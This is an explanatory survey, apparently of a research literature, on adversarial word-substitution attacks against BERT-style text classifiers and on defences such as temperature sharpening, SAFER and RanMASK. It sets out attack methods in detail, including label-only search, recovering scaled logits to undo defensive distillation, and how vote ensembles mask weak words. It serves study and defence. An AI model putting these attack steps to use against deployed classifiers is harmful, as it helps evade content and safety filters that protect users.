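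*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar stepping stone, called an anchor. Its results also show that the rankings of these attacks can change between experiments. For AG News rewrites against BERT, Ye and colleagues measured a similarity of 60.5% for the genetic attack and 63.2% for TextHoaxer. In the SSPAttack experiments, TextHoaxer had almost the same similarity, 63.9%, but the genetic attack scored higher, at 68.7%.

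### Learning importance from label changes

TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every position and every candidate word, and updates it using a fixed reward of 0.5. If replacing one substitute with another leaves the label wrong, the new word gains 0.5 and the old word loses 1. The position's total falls by 0.5 because the attack apparently didn't depend much on that position. If the change brings back the correct label, the signs reverse and the total rises. In the running example, replacing "grand" with "excellent" would bring back "positive", which would raise the importance of the position that "superb" originally held.

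The attack tends to alter positions with low totals, where the original word is most likely to fit. When Yu and colleagues removed the table, the success rate on IMDB reviews fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the share of changed words rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. The table therefore mainly reduces the number of words the attack changes.

*LBA* (2026) also learns from label changes, but uses them to choose which texts to query. It adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The attack starts with random substitutions and restores some of the original words. From then on, it works only on the positions that still differ from the original, repeating three steps until the query budget runs out.

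First, it picks one of these positions at random and replaces the word there with a random synonym to get a candidate $x'$. It may return to the same position many times, so early choices aren't final, unlike in a greedy search.

Next, it rates the candidate with a target function:

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x), \qquad A(x') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

Here $j$ is the position the candidate changed, and $f(j)$ counts how often position $j$ has been among the changes that produced a wrong label. $A$ is therefore LBA's estimate of word importance. $Q$ measures the quality of the text:

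$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,R$$

$S$ is the similarity to the original, and $C$ is how far the share of changed words has fallen since the random start. $G$ is 0 if the candidate has more grammatical errors than the current text, and 1 otherwise. $R$ compares the candidate's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the text, with that of the starting example. As printed, $R$ grows as the text becomes less fluent, which looks like a mistake, since the attack is meant to produce fluent text.

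Finally, the attack compares the candidate with the current text $x^*$ and computes an acceptance rate:

$$\alpha(x', x^*) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

The function $g$ is the chance of moving from one text to the other, and LBA bases it on how similar each text is to the original. With the paper's formula, the ratio of the two $g$ terms is $e^{S(x^*, x) - S(x', x)}$, which is close to 1 when the two texts are about equally similar to the original. LBA draws a random number between 0 and a constant $\beta$ and accepts the candidate if $\alpha$ is larger than that number.

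Suppose the attack has recorded three label changes at the position of "superb" and one at the position of "quickly". If the last change was at "quickly" and the candidate changes "superb", the ratio of the two importance terms is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so $\alpha$ is 1 with everything else equal. In the opposite case the ratio is about 0.14, so with $\beta = 1$ the attack would accept roughly one such candidate in seven.

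LBA queries the victim model only on candidates it has accepted. Each accepted candidate becomes the current text. If the victim mislabels it, LBA restores any original words it can and updates its counts. In a test on short film reviews, the victim mislabeled 28.8% of accepted candidates, compared with 21.8% when LBA used only the quality term. At 28.8%, a label carries up to 0.87 bits of information, close to the two-class maximum of 1 bit.

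LBA's refinement helps most when queries are scarce. With 50 queries per MR review against BERT, LBA changed 14.0% of the words in its adversarial texts, while the other label-only attacks changed between 21.6% (TextHoaxer) and 31.0% (the genetic attack). With 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% and the next best, HQA-Attack, changed 14.4%.

### Working outwards from the original

Two attacks follow the same order of steps as a score-based search but try to recover the word ranking from labels. TextDecepter (Saxena, 2020) splits the text into sentences and classifies each one alone. If a positive review contains some sentences labeled "positive" and some labeled "negative", TextDecepter joins the negative ones and adds positive ones until the label becomes positive. A sentence that changes the label by itself ranks highest, and one that changes it only alongside others ranks lower. Within sentences,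 TextDecepter ranks words by part of speech, with adjectives ahead of adverbs.

These mixtures of sentences also help TextDecepter choose synonyms. They contain less evidence for "positive" than the full review, so a single synonym is more likely to change their label. TextDecepter keeps a synonym that changes a mixture's label, even if the full review's label hasn't changed yet. The method assumes that sentences contribute additively to the label, and the number of combinations doubles with every positive sentence. When Saxena stopped using the mixtures, BERT's accuracy on IMDB after the attack rose from 30.9% to 63.2%.

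LimeAttack, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), masks random sets of words in copies of the text and asks for the label of each copy. It makes as many copies as the text has words. It then fits a linear model that predicts a copy's label from the words left in it, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The attack uses each word's coefficient as its importance and replaces the most important words first, keeping up to ten versions of the text at each step.

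The linear model can rank words only if the masked copies get different labels. If masking "superb" and "quickly" together left a logit gap of 1.5, the classifier would still label that copy positive, and the copy would give no information about either word. The ranking still helps on real classifiers. With 1,000 queries against BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of MR reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random.

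### What it costs on undefended classifiers

An attack that sees only labels can succeed much less often than one that also sees scores. Against a recurrent network on IMDB, TextDecepter, which uses only labels, succeeded on 64.0% of reviews and took an average of 1,918 queries. Saxena reports a 99.7% success rate on the same reviews for TextFooler, which uses scores.

Attacks that start from a random misclassified text do much better. Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy to 1.1% on IMDB and 5.8% on AG News, compared with 13.6% and 12.5% for TextFooler. It also changed about half as many words. However, the comparison did not hold both attacks to the same query budget.

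The LBA experiments set a query limit based on the number of queries TextFooler usually needs. They also included TextBugger, a score-based attack that ranks sentences first, then words. Each table cell gives the success rate against BERT, then the average share of words changed in successful attacks.

| Dataset (average words) | Query budget | LBA (labels) | TextFooler (scores) | TextBugger (scores) |
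|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | 50 | 90.7%, 14.0% | 13.7%, 11.4% | 32.6%, 10.2% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6%, 12.1% | 73.2%, 14.9% | 63.3%, 13.3% |
| AG News (43) | 100 | 78.0%, 14.3% | 16.1%, 6.3% | 23.9%, 7.6% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7%, 12.7% | 55.9%, 14.4% | 56.8%, 16.8% |
| Yelp (152) | 200 | 97.1%, 8.2% | 32.2%, 7.7% | 38.4%, 8.8% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6%, 6.6% | 80.1%, 8.3% | 76.4%, 9.4% |
| IMDB (215) | 400 | 87.3%, 4.2% | 40.3%, 3.1% | 44.8%, 4.7% |
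| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3%, 3.7% | 75.0%, 5.4% | 76.1%, 7.7% |

LBA has the highest success rate in every row because of its random start, not its sampling method. All five label-only attacks in the experiment share this start, so they have the same success rate. An attack succeeds if the random start finds a misclassified text, and the later steps only improve that text. The success columns therefore compare random multi-word substitution with a greedy search.

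The gap is narrower on older networks. Against a recurrent network on MR with 150 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 95.6% of reviews and LBA on 97.4%. Against a convolutional network on AG News with 300 queries, TextFooler did slightly better, with a success rate of 89.2% compared with 88.3% for LBA.

Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with the two population-based attacks that use scores, Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack and Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per text, choose from four synonyms per word and change at most 25% of the words. The cells again give the success rate against BERT and the share of words changed.

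| Dataset | TextHacker (labels) | Genetic (scores) | Particle swarm (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 63.2%, 11.9% | 40.5%, 13.4% | 45.8%, 12.1% |
| IMDB | 81.5%, 3.4% | 50.9%, 5.0% | 60.3%, 3.7% |
| MR | 73.1%, 11.4% | 65.6%, 10.9% | 74.4%, 10.7% |
| Yelp | 63.2%, 6.7% | 36.6%, 8.6% | 47.9%, 7.5% |
| Yahoo Answers | 87.2%, 6.3% | 64.2%, 7.6% | 64.7%, 6.6% |

TextHacker does best on four of the five datasets. But 2,000 queries is very few for the other two attacks, and their results depend heavily on how many texts they keep at once (the population). In a separate test on IMDB, the score-based genetic attack succeeded on 35.5% of reviews with a population of 30 and on 88.2% with a population of four, compared with 81.5% for TextHacker. With a population of four, it changed 9.4% of the words, nearly three times TextHacker's 3.4%, so TextHacker's clearest advantage is that it changes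 fewer words.

Queries also take time. On Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker succeeded on 15 of 20 IMDB reviews and took 5.7 minutes for each. Saxena notes that the language services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft return scores, so an attacker there may not need to rely on labels alone.

### How the limits on changes affect the result

A label-only attack's success rate depends heavily on how many words it may change. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. With 100 queries per text against BERT on AG News, LimeAttack succeeded on 14.6% of the texts and TextHoaxer on 9.8%. In the LBA experiments, TextHoaxer also attacked BERT on AG News with 100 queries per text. Its success rate was 78.0%, and it changed 25.4% of the words on average.

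The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the limit on changed words probably explains most of this gap. TextFooler reached its 16.1% in the LBA experiment while changing only 6.3% of words on average. The random start's large lead over greedy search might therefore shrink or disappear under a strict limit.

The rewritten texts also may not keep their meaning. LBA's own examples include a restaurant review in which "top notch" service became "top buttocks". Ten volunteers labelled LBA's adversarial texts and agreed with the original label on 90.6% of IMDB reviews, but only 70.4% of the short MR reviews. An MR review has about 20 words, so a few bad substitutions can easily change what it says.

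OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a similar result for the texts LBA produced with the smallest budget. It assigned the original label to 66.2% of the MR texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. If only those 66.2% count as valid, LBA's success rate on MR with 50 queries falls from 90.7% to about 60%. That is still well above the score-based attacks' unadjusted success rates in the same row, although nobody checked those attacks' texts in the same way.

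### Why labels sometimes appear to beat scores

An attacker who receives scores can also use label-only attacks, so having scores can't make the best available attack worse. When a label-only attack outperforms a score-based one, the cause must be how the attacks search or how the experiment compares them.

The query budget explains much of LBA's lead in the smallest tests. TextFooler needs 21 queries to classify a 20-word review and rank its words. With a budget of 50, the remaining 29 may not be enough to test all the substitutes for its first word. A random start can change several words, using one query for each, and may cross the decision boundary before TextFooler has replaced anything. On IMDB, ranking 215 words takes more than half of the 400-query budget.

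The random start can also find word changes that alter the label only when made together. TextFooler's greedy search can miss these because it combines only changes that each lower the correct class's score. The random start also skips TextFooler's check on sentence similarity.

TextFooler also stops at the first wrong label, even if some of its earlier changes have become unnecessary. Label-only attacks use the rest of their budget to restore original words and find closer synonyms, so they end with fewer changes when the budget is large. A score-based attacker could do the same clean-up after a greedy search, or begin with the same random substitutions and use scores to choose which to undo. None of the comparisons above includes a score-based attack that does either.

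## Why does a sharp output distribution hide the weak words?

When the output distribution is sharp, the classifier's confidence stays at almost exactly 1 until an edit brings the text close to the decision boundary. Sharpening only scales each edit's effect on the logits by a constant factor, so the same words are weak, but the attacker can no longer find them by watching the confidence fall.

### How far an edit moves the score

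For a classifier with two classes, let $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The score $p$ of the correct class, and the slope of that score, are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

The slope is the change in the score for a small change in the gap. Lowering the temperature increases the slope by dividing by a smaller $T$, but also reduces it because $1-p$ shrinks as the confidence approaches 1. For a correctly classified text at a low temperature, $1-p$ is roughly $e^{-m/T}$, which shrinks much faster than $1/T$ grows. The slope therefore goes to 0 as $T$ goes to 0 for any fixed nonzero gap. At a gap of exactly 0, the score is one half at every temperature, and the slope is $1/(4T)$, which grows without limit as $T$ goes to 0. When the output is sharp, nearly all the change in the score therefore happens in a narrow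 band around the decision boundary.

The review "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly" has a gap of 4.0. At that gap, the slope is 0.018 at a temperature of 1, 0.0007 at 0.5 and about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ at 0.1. The slope peaks at 0.056 when the temperature is about 2.6, so small edits to this review would show most clearly in an output somewhat flatter than normal.

Deleting a word can change the gap by a large amount, so the slope only roughly predicts the effect of the deletion. At a low temperature, the score falls by close to 0 if the text stays on the correct side of the boundary and by close to 1 if it crosses. The attacker then learns little more from the score than from the label.

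Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, make the same argument for any number of classes. An extremely overconfident model gives nearly the same confidence for every text, so for most directions $d$ in which an attacker could change the input $x$,

$$d^{T}\,\nabla_x P(\hat c \mid x) \approx 0$$

where $P(\hat c \mid x)$ is the confidence in the predicted class. They note that text has no true gradient, so the formula stands for the effect of discrete edits such as replacing a word.

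### The review at a temperature of 0.1

At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax divides the logits by 0.1, which makes every gap ten times larger.

| Text sent to the classifier | Logit gap | Gap divided by $T$ | Score for positive, in single precision | Score for negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4.0 | 40 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Without "superb" | 2.0 | 20 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
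| Without "quickly" | 3.5 | 35 | 1 | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Neural networks commonly compute in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. The largest single-precision number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$. All three positive scores are closer to 1 than that, so they round to exactly 1. As a result, "superb" and "quickly" both have an importance of 0, down from 0.101 and 0.011 at a temperature of 1.

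The negative scores still separate the two words, because single precision can store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. Deleting "superb" multiplies the negative score by about 500 million, and deleting "quickly" multiplies it by about 150. An attacker who receives these scores unrounded can also recover the scaled gap $m/T$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the positive score to the negative score. The gap is 40 for the full text, 20 without "superb" and 35 without "quickly", so the attacker can rank the words correctly without knowing the temperature.

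Standard attack code doesn't use the negative score in this way. TextAttack rates each altered text by 1 minus the probability of the correct class, and it normally handles probabilities in single precision. Once the correct class's probability rounds to 1, every text gets a rating of 0. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, as originally described, uses the target class's score as its fitness, so it would avoid this kind of rounding.

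### Rounding and ties

With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature does not change how the attack ranks words by importance. The score rises with the gap between the two logits at every temperature, so the deletion that leaves the smaller gap always causes the larger fall in the score. The same is true when the attack compares substitutes for a word, so TextFooler would make the same changes at a temperature of 0.1 as at 1.

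Its ranking fails only when rounding turns different scores into ties. How soon that happens depends on how many digits the attacker receives.

| Precision of the score | Score becomes exactly 1 when $m/T$ exceeds | Temperature below which deleting "superb" has no visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 5.3 | 0.38 |
| Four decimal places | 9.9 | 0.20 |
| Single precision | about 17 | 0.12 |
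| Double precision (64 bits) | about 37 | 0.05 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a service that computed and returned its scores in double precision would still reveal that "superb" matters more than "quickly". If it rounded the scores to four decimal places, it would hide both words. A provider that rounds its scores therefore needs much less sharpening to hide the same words.

### More classes, and the PWWS formula

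With more than two classes, temperature can change the order of the words even without rounding. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, a paper on image classifiers, write out how the top class's probability depends on all its rivals. In terms of temperature, their formula is

$$\frac{1}{p_t} = 1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)/T}$$

where $t$ is the top class. At a temperature of 1, several distant rivals can together outweigh one close rival. At a low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum.

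Suppose a news classifier with four classes labels a text "sport", with a logit gap of 5 to each of the other classes. Deleting one word cuts all three gaps to 2. Deleting another cuts the gap to "business" to 1.5 but widens the other two to 6. At a temperature of 1, the score for "sport" falls by 0.269 for the first word and 0.166 for the second, so the first ranks higher. At a temperature of 0.25, the falls are 0.0010 and 0.0025, and the order reverses. The new order may be no worse for the attacker, because the label changes as soon as any one class scores higher than "sport", and the second deletion leaves the smallest gap to close.

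Temperature can change the order in which PWWS replaces words even with two classes, because PWWS weights the effect of each word's best substitute by a softmax over the words' saliencies. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.25 and a best substitute that lowers the score by 0.101, while another has 0.03 and 0.112. The first word's weight is about 1.25 times the second's, so it ranks first. At a low temperature both saliencies are close to 0, so the weights are almost equal and the second word ranks first because its substitute lowers the score more.

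Rounding affects PWWS the same way it affects TextFooler. TextAttack's version multiplies each word's weight by the attack's rating of the text after the best substitution for that word. If that rating is 0 for every word, all the products are 0 and the words tie.

### What an attacker can recover

An attacker can undo temperature sharpening if the scores keep enough digits. An attacker with the logits can apply any temperature, and one with unrounded probabilities can do the same by raising them to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Temperature doesn't change the predicted label, so an adversarial example found at one temperature works at every other.

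Researchers had already run into this problem in image classifiers, with a defence called defensive distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at a temperature of 1. The second network learns to produce large logits to compensate for the high temperature, so its output is extremely sharp when the temperature is lowered to 1. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the probabilities of all the classes except the top one become too small for 32-bit numbers and round to 0. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) describes the same effect, known as gradient masking, on the gradients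 that white-box attackers use.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reversed the effect by dividing the logits by the training temperature, after which the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. This correction requires the logits. If an attacker receives only probabilities rounded to 1 and 0, the equivalent operation, raising them to a power, leaves them unchanged.

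A defender can also make the temperature harder to undo by changing it for every query. Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies the logits by a new random factor each time, such as one between 0.5 and 1,000. The label never changes, but the attacker can't tell whether a score fell because of the edit or the factor. Averaging repeated queries recovers some of the information. In a test on small images with factors between 0.5 and 10, one attack's success rate rose from 40.5% with one query per step to 55.5% with ten. With factors up to 1,000, it rose only from 36.3% to 42.5%.

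Counting votes discards information before the attacker sees the output. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, classify many copies of a text, each with some words masked at random. A vote ensemble reports the share of copies that vote for each class. With the 100 copies they used in their attack experiments, that share can change only in steps of 0.01.

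Suppose all 100 copies of the review vote "positive", with logit gaps ranging from 1 to 6, and deleting "superb" lowers every gap by 0.9. No copy changes its vote, so the score stays at 1. A logit ensemble would show the average gap falling by 0.9. Many sets of logits produce the same vote count, so no temperature can recover the logits from the vote count.

When the copies don't all agree, an attacker can learn more by repeating a query, because the defence draws new masks each time, but this is slow. If an edit lowers the true share of "positive" votes from 99% to 98.5%, the attacker would need to query each version about 40 times to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. If every possible copy votes "positive" both before and after the edit, repeating the query doesn't help.

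### A greedy search on a plateau

Ties affect a greedy search when it ranks the words and again when it chooses substitutes. If every word has the same importance, the ranking depends on how the program orders equal values. TextAttack passes the values to a general-purpose sorting function and has no separate rule for ties.

The attack's success can then depend on the order. In the review, replacing "superb" with "grand" leaves a gap of 1.5, and replacing "quickly" with "hastily" leaves 2.2. Making both changes gives −0.3, which changes the label. Suppose no other substitution helps. At a temperature of 0.1 in single precision, "grand" lowers the score from 1 to 0.9999997, while "hastily" leaves it at exactly 1.

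If TextFooler tries to replace "superb" first, it keeps "grand" because the score falls slightly. Replacing "quickly" with "hastily" then changes the label. If it starts with "quickly", "hastily" appears to have no effect, so it leaves "quickly" unchanged. It then replaces "superb" with "grand" but never returns to "quickly", so it misses the adversarial example, which needs both replacements. If the service rounds its scores to four decimal places, "grand" also appears to have no effect, and the attack misses the example in either order.

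Zeng and colleagues describe greedy attacks on sharp outputs as trapped in local minima, and they conclude that attackers have to switch to decision-based attacks. When the scores are exactly equal, "plateau" is a more accurate term. Every change at a local minimum makes the attacker's position worse, whereas changes on a plateau all give the same score, even though some bring the text closer to the boundary. TextFooler stops in both situations because it accepts only changes that lower the score. A search that accepted ties could keep moving, but it would choose its direction at random. Zeng and colleagues also write that changing more than one word at a time would greatly reduce the apparent robustness of a vote ensemble, since a large enough step can cross the plateau.

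### Why very flat outputs also cause trouble

At a very high temperature, every score is close to one half in a two-class task:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4T}$$

Each edit still changes the score in proportion to its effect on the gap, but the changes become too small to measure. Raina and colleagues tested a model whose average confidence was 50.00007%. Single-precision numbers just above one half are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so that average is about twelve steps above 50%, the lowest confidence a two-class model can have. If the review's gap of 4.0 spanned those twelve steps, deleting "superb" would lower the score by six steps and deleting "quickly" by one or two, while words with a much smaller effect would tie.

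Flat outputs make the word ranking less distinct, while sharp outputs can erase it. This may be why the flat model's robust accuracy under TextFooler was only slightly higher than the normal model's (21.0% vs. 17.8%). With more than two classes, a high temperature can also change the order of the words, because the top class's score then depends on its average gap to all the other classes, with no extra weight on the closest one.

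### How much the rankings change in practice

Raina and colleagues measured how overconfidence affects word rankings. They took a sentiment classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and made an overconfident version by lowering its temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. For each text in Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short film reviews, they ranked the words as an attack would in its first step, once with the original classifier and once with the overconfident one. They compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

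The average correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. The standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.26, so the correlation varied widely from text to text.

Rotten Tomatoes has only two classes, and the two versions' logits differ only by a constant factor. With exact arithmetic, TextFooler's correlation would therefore have been 1, so rounding and ties are the most likely cause of the difference. Lowering the temperature adds no randomness, although Raina and colleagues describe the signal the attack receives as noisy. They don't report how many words tied. The wide variation may arise because texts near the decision boundary keep most of their ranking while confidently classified texts lose it. For PWWS, the product formula could also explain part of the change, although the paper says words are ranked by saliency, and that order would stay the same without rounding.

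Losing the word ranking probably isn't the main reason that attacks on overconfident models fail. Yoo and colleagues also compared deletion ranking with random order on these film reviews, under the name MR. With substitutes from word vectors, attacks on BERT succeeded 17.0% of the time using deletion ranking and 17.6% using random order. The corresponding rates were 54.0% and 53.4% with WordNet, and 53.6% and 48.8% with HowNet. Losing the ranking completely therefore lowered the success rate by at most 4.8 percentage points. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, overconfidence raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%.

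The random-order attack still used scores to choose substitutes. An attacker facing a sharp output often can't do that either, and this may matter more than being unable to use scores to find the weak words. The comparison is indirect because the two papers attacked different models under different constraints, and neither measured the two effects separately.

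## What happens when a defence counts votes instead of averaging scores?

SAFER and RanMASK are defences that classify many randomly altered copies of a text, then either average the logits or count each copy's predicted label as a vote. On AG News, switching SAFER from averaging to voting, with nothing else changed, raised its robust accuracy under TextFooler from 26.1% to 78.6%. Zeng and colleagues, who designed RanMASK and made this comparison, say much of the gain arises because voting hides the classifier's weak points from score-based attacks.

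### How the two defences work

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make their copies by swapping words for related ones. The method has four steps:

1. For each word, SAFER collects its synonyms, then their synonyms, and so on, and keeps the 100 nearest words as the word's substitution list.
2. During training, it replaces the words of each text with random words from their lists, so that the network learns to classify altered texts.
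3. To classify a new text, it makes many copies in the same way, choosing a substitute for each word independently.
4. The network labels every copy, and the most common label wins.

RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them. It substitutes a mask symbol for a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, so one copy of the earlier review might read "The ___ is superb and ___ story moves ___". BERT and its relative RoBERTa handle such gaps fairly well because of their pre-training, and RanMASK trains the network further on masked texts. With 100 copies per text, each query requires about 100 times as much computation from the defender.

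RanMASK relies on adversarial examples being fragile. An adversarial example usually works only if several changed words appear together, and a random mask is likely to hide at least one of them. An optional version uses a language model to choose which words to mask, favouring those that fit their context badly, because an attacker is more likely to have put them there.

Either defence can count votes or average logits, and the two rules can give different labels. Suppose three copies of a review have logit gaps of 5, −1 and −1 in favour of "positive". The average gap is 1, so the logit ensemble outputs "positive", but the vote ensemble outputs "negative" by two votes to one. A copy with a large gap can outweigh the others in an average, but it still counts as only one vote.

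### What RanMASK can guarantee

RanMASK comes with a certificate, a proof that no attack can change the label of a given text by altering up to a certain number of words. The proof relies on the copies in which the mask hides every changed word. These are identical to masked copies of the original text, so their votes cannot change.

There are 84 ways to mask six words of the nine-word review, and each masked copy gets one vote. If the attacker changes one word, that word is masked in 56 copies and visible in 28. In the worst case, all 28 votes switch from "positive" to "negative". If at least 71 of the 84 votes were originally "positive", at least 43 still are, which is a majority. If the attacker changes two words, both are masked in only 35 copies, which is less than a majority, so the proof can't guarantee the result.

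For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible, the share of copies that show at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

Let $p$ be the share of all possible copies of the original text that vote for the correct class. The certificate holds if

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

where $\beta$ is the share of correct votes among the copies that show at least one of the positions the attacker changes. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the worst case in the example above. There are far too many possible copies to check them all, so RanMASK classifies 5,000 and uses a lower limit for $p$ that holds with 95% confidence.

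The certificate holds however the attacker chooses new words, so it covers misspellings and substitutes from BERT as well as synonyms. It doesn't cover deleted words. It also applies only when the defence takes a vote, because the proof counts labels and doesn't limit how far one copy's logits can move the average.

SAFER's certificate needs more information about the attacker, because it assumes that every substitute comes from a synonym table the defender knows. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same substitution list, swapping them hardly changes the copies. Suppose the list for "superb" shares at least 95 of its 100 words with the list of any of its synonyms, and the list for "quickly" shares at least 98. Replacing both words can then move any class's vote share by at most $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.069$. SAFER guarantees the label if the leading class is ahead by more than twice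 that.

With BERT on IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35% of reviews even when the attacker could replace every word at once. In the same paper, TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

### Two problems with RanMASK's certificate

Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ rather than setting it to 1. They choose the changed positions at random, find that $\beta$ is very close to $p$, and use $p$ in its place. This makes the test easier to pass, but an attacker doesn't choose positions at random.

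Suppose 58% of all copies vote "positive", including every one of the 10% that show a particular word. Replacing that word could flip all of those votes and leave 48%, which changes the label. With $\beta = 1$, the test gives $0.58 - 0.10 = 0.48$ and correctly issues no certificate. With $\beta = 0.58$, it gives $0.58 - 0.58 \times 0.10 = 0.522$ and wrongly issues one. The certificate is therefore guaranteed to hold against every attack only if $\beta$ is 1 or another value that covers the attacker's best choice of positions.

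The second problem is that the paper reports a result its own test rules out. In the headline result, RanMASK masks 90% of words and can certify more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words. On SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the best figure is two words. However, $p - \beta\Delta$ can never exceed $1 - \Delta$, the share of copies that hide all the changes. At a masking rate of 40%, a single changed word is hidden in only about 40% of copies, so no classifier could pass the test, yet the paper reports a median of one certified word at that rate.

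The discrepancy comes from the published procedure, which counts up from zero changed words and returns the first number that fails the test instead of the last number that passes. The figures are therefore probably one too high, which would make the best results four words on AG News and one on SST2.

Either way, the guarantee covers fewer changes than many attacks make. TextFooler changed 22% of the words when it attacked BERT on AG News, or about nine words in a text of average length. Researchers have to run an experiment to measure robust accuracy under such an attack.

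### The comparison on AG News

The experiment used BERT and three attacks from the TextAttack library. Each cell gives robust accuracy with averaged logits, then with votes. The last column gives the average entropy of the defence's output on 1,000 texts at the start of a TextFooler attack.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% | |
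| SAFER | 26.1%, 78.6% | 29.0%, 63.4% | 31.9%, 78.4% | 0.006 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2%, 68.6% | 25.6%, 63.0% | 23.4%, 77.1% | 0.025 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3%, 51.9% | 38.3%, 46.3% | 39.6%, 51.8% | 0.587 |

Voting helps in every row. SAFER gains 34 to 53 percentage points and RanMASK with 5% masking gains 37 to 55, but RanMASK with 90% masking gains only 5 to 12. The two defences with large gains also have very sharp outputs. RanMASK's output entropy rises steadily with the masking rate, to 0.036 at 10% masking and 0.102 at 50%.

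These entropies imply that the copies usually agreed completely. With 100 copies, the smallest possible disagreement is 99 votes to one, which has an entropy of 0.056 using natural logarithms. If the measured entropies describe votes from 100 copies, as in the attack tests, SAFER's average of 0.006 means that at least 89% of its votes were unanimous. For RanMASK with 5% masking, at least 55% were.

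Which defence looks better can depend on whether they use votes or logits. Under TextFooler, SAFER beats RanMASK with 90% masking by 27 points when both use votes, but loses by 21 points when both use logits. Zeng and colleagues note that SAFER had an advantage in this test because it used the same synonym table as TextFooler.

Some of the gain from votes could be real. SAFER's certificate on IMDB applies to the vote ensemble, so no attack that keeps to its synonym table can push robust accuracy much below 87%. Voting also stops a few copies with extreme logits from deciding the label. But the DeepWordBug results are hard to explain this way. That attack misspells words, which SAFER's certificate doesn't cover, yet SAFER with votes still keeps 78.4%, almost the same as under TextFooler.

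A simple check would be to run the vote ensemble on the adversarial texts that fooled the logit ensemble. If they fooled it too, the attack on votes had missed adversarial examples that existed. The paper doesn't report this test.

### Why masking 5% looks so good

Masking 5% of a 43-word news item hides two words in each copy. If the attacker changes one word, about 95% of the copies still contain the changed word, so the defence can't certify robustness to even one change at this masking rate. When it averages the copies' logits, its robust accuracy under TextFooler is 13.2%, not far above the 5.6% of an undefended BERT. Counting the copies' votes instead raises that to 68.6%, which is higher than the 51.9% of the version that masks 90%.

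The copies differ by only a few words, so the network gives nearly all of them the same label. A small edit to the original usually leaves that label unchanged in every copy, so the vote share stays at 1. With 90% masking, each copy shows about four words, and different copies often contain evidence for different classes. The votes are then split before any edit is made, and an edit can change the vote share.

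Zeng and colleagues also tested masking rates in between. With logits, robust accuracy generally rose as the masking rate increased and was highest at 90%. With votes, it fell steeply between 5% and 30% and then rose again. They warn that a developer who tunes the masking rate using votes could choose the wrong setting, and they recommend about 90% for AG News under either rule.

That rate doesn't suit every task. A news item usually contains many words that point to its topic, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two. On SST2, masking 90% of the words reduced clean accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing. The researchers used 30% for SST2, which kept clean accuracy at 92.4%.

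### Other datasets and another defence

The rest of the RanMASK experiments used RoBERTa. The cells again give robust accuracy with logits, then with votes.

| Dataset (share masked) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (90%) | 42.7%, 55.1% | 30.0%, 41.1% | 45.4%, 57.5% |
| SST2 (30%) | 8.9%, 12.9% | 9.5%, 11.4% | 21.1%, 27.5% |
| SNLI (15%) | 10.8%, 21.5% | 1.2%, 5.8% | 6.8%, 23.0% |
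| IMDB (30%) | 23.5%, 18.0% | 22.0%, 17.0% | 62.0%, 66.0% |

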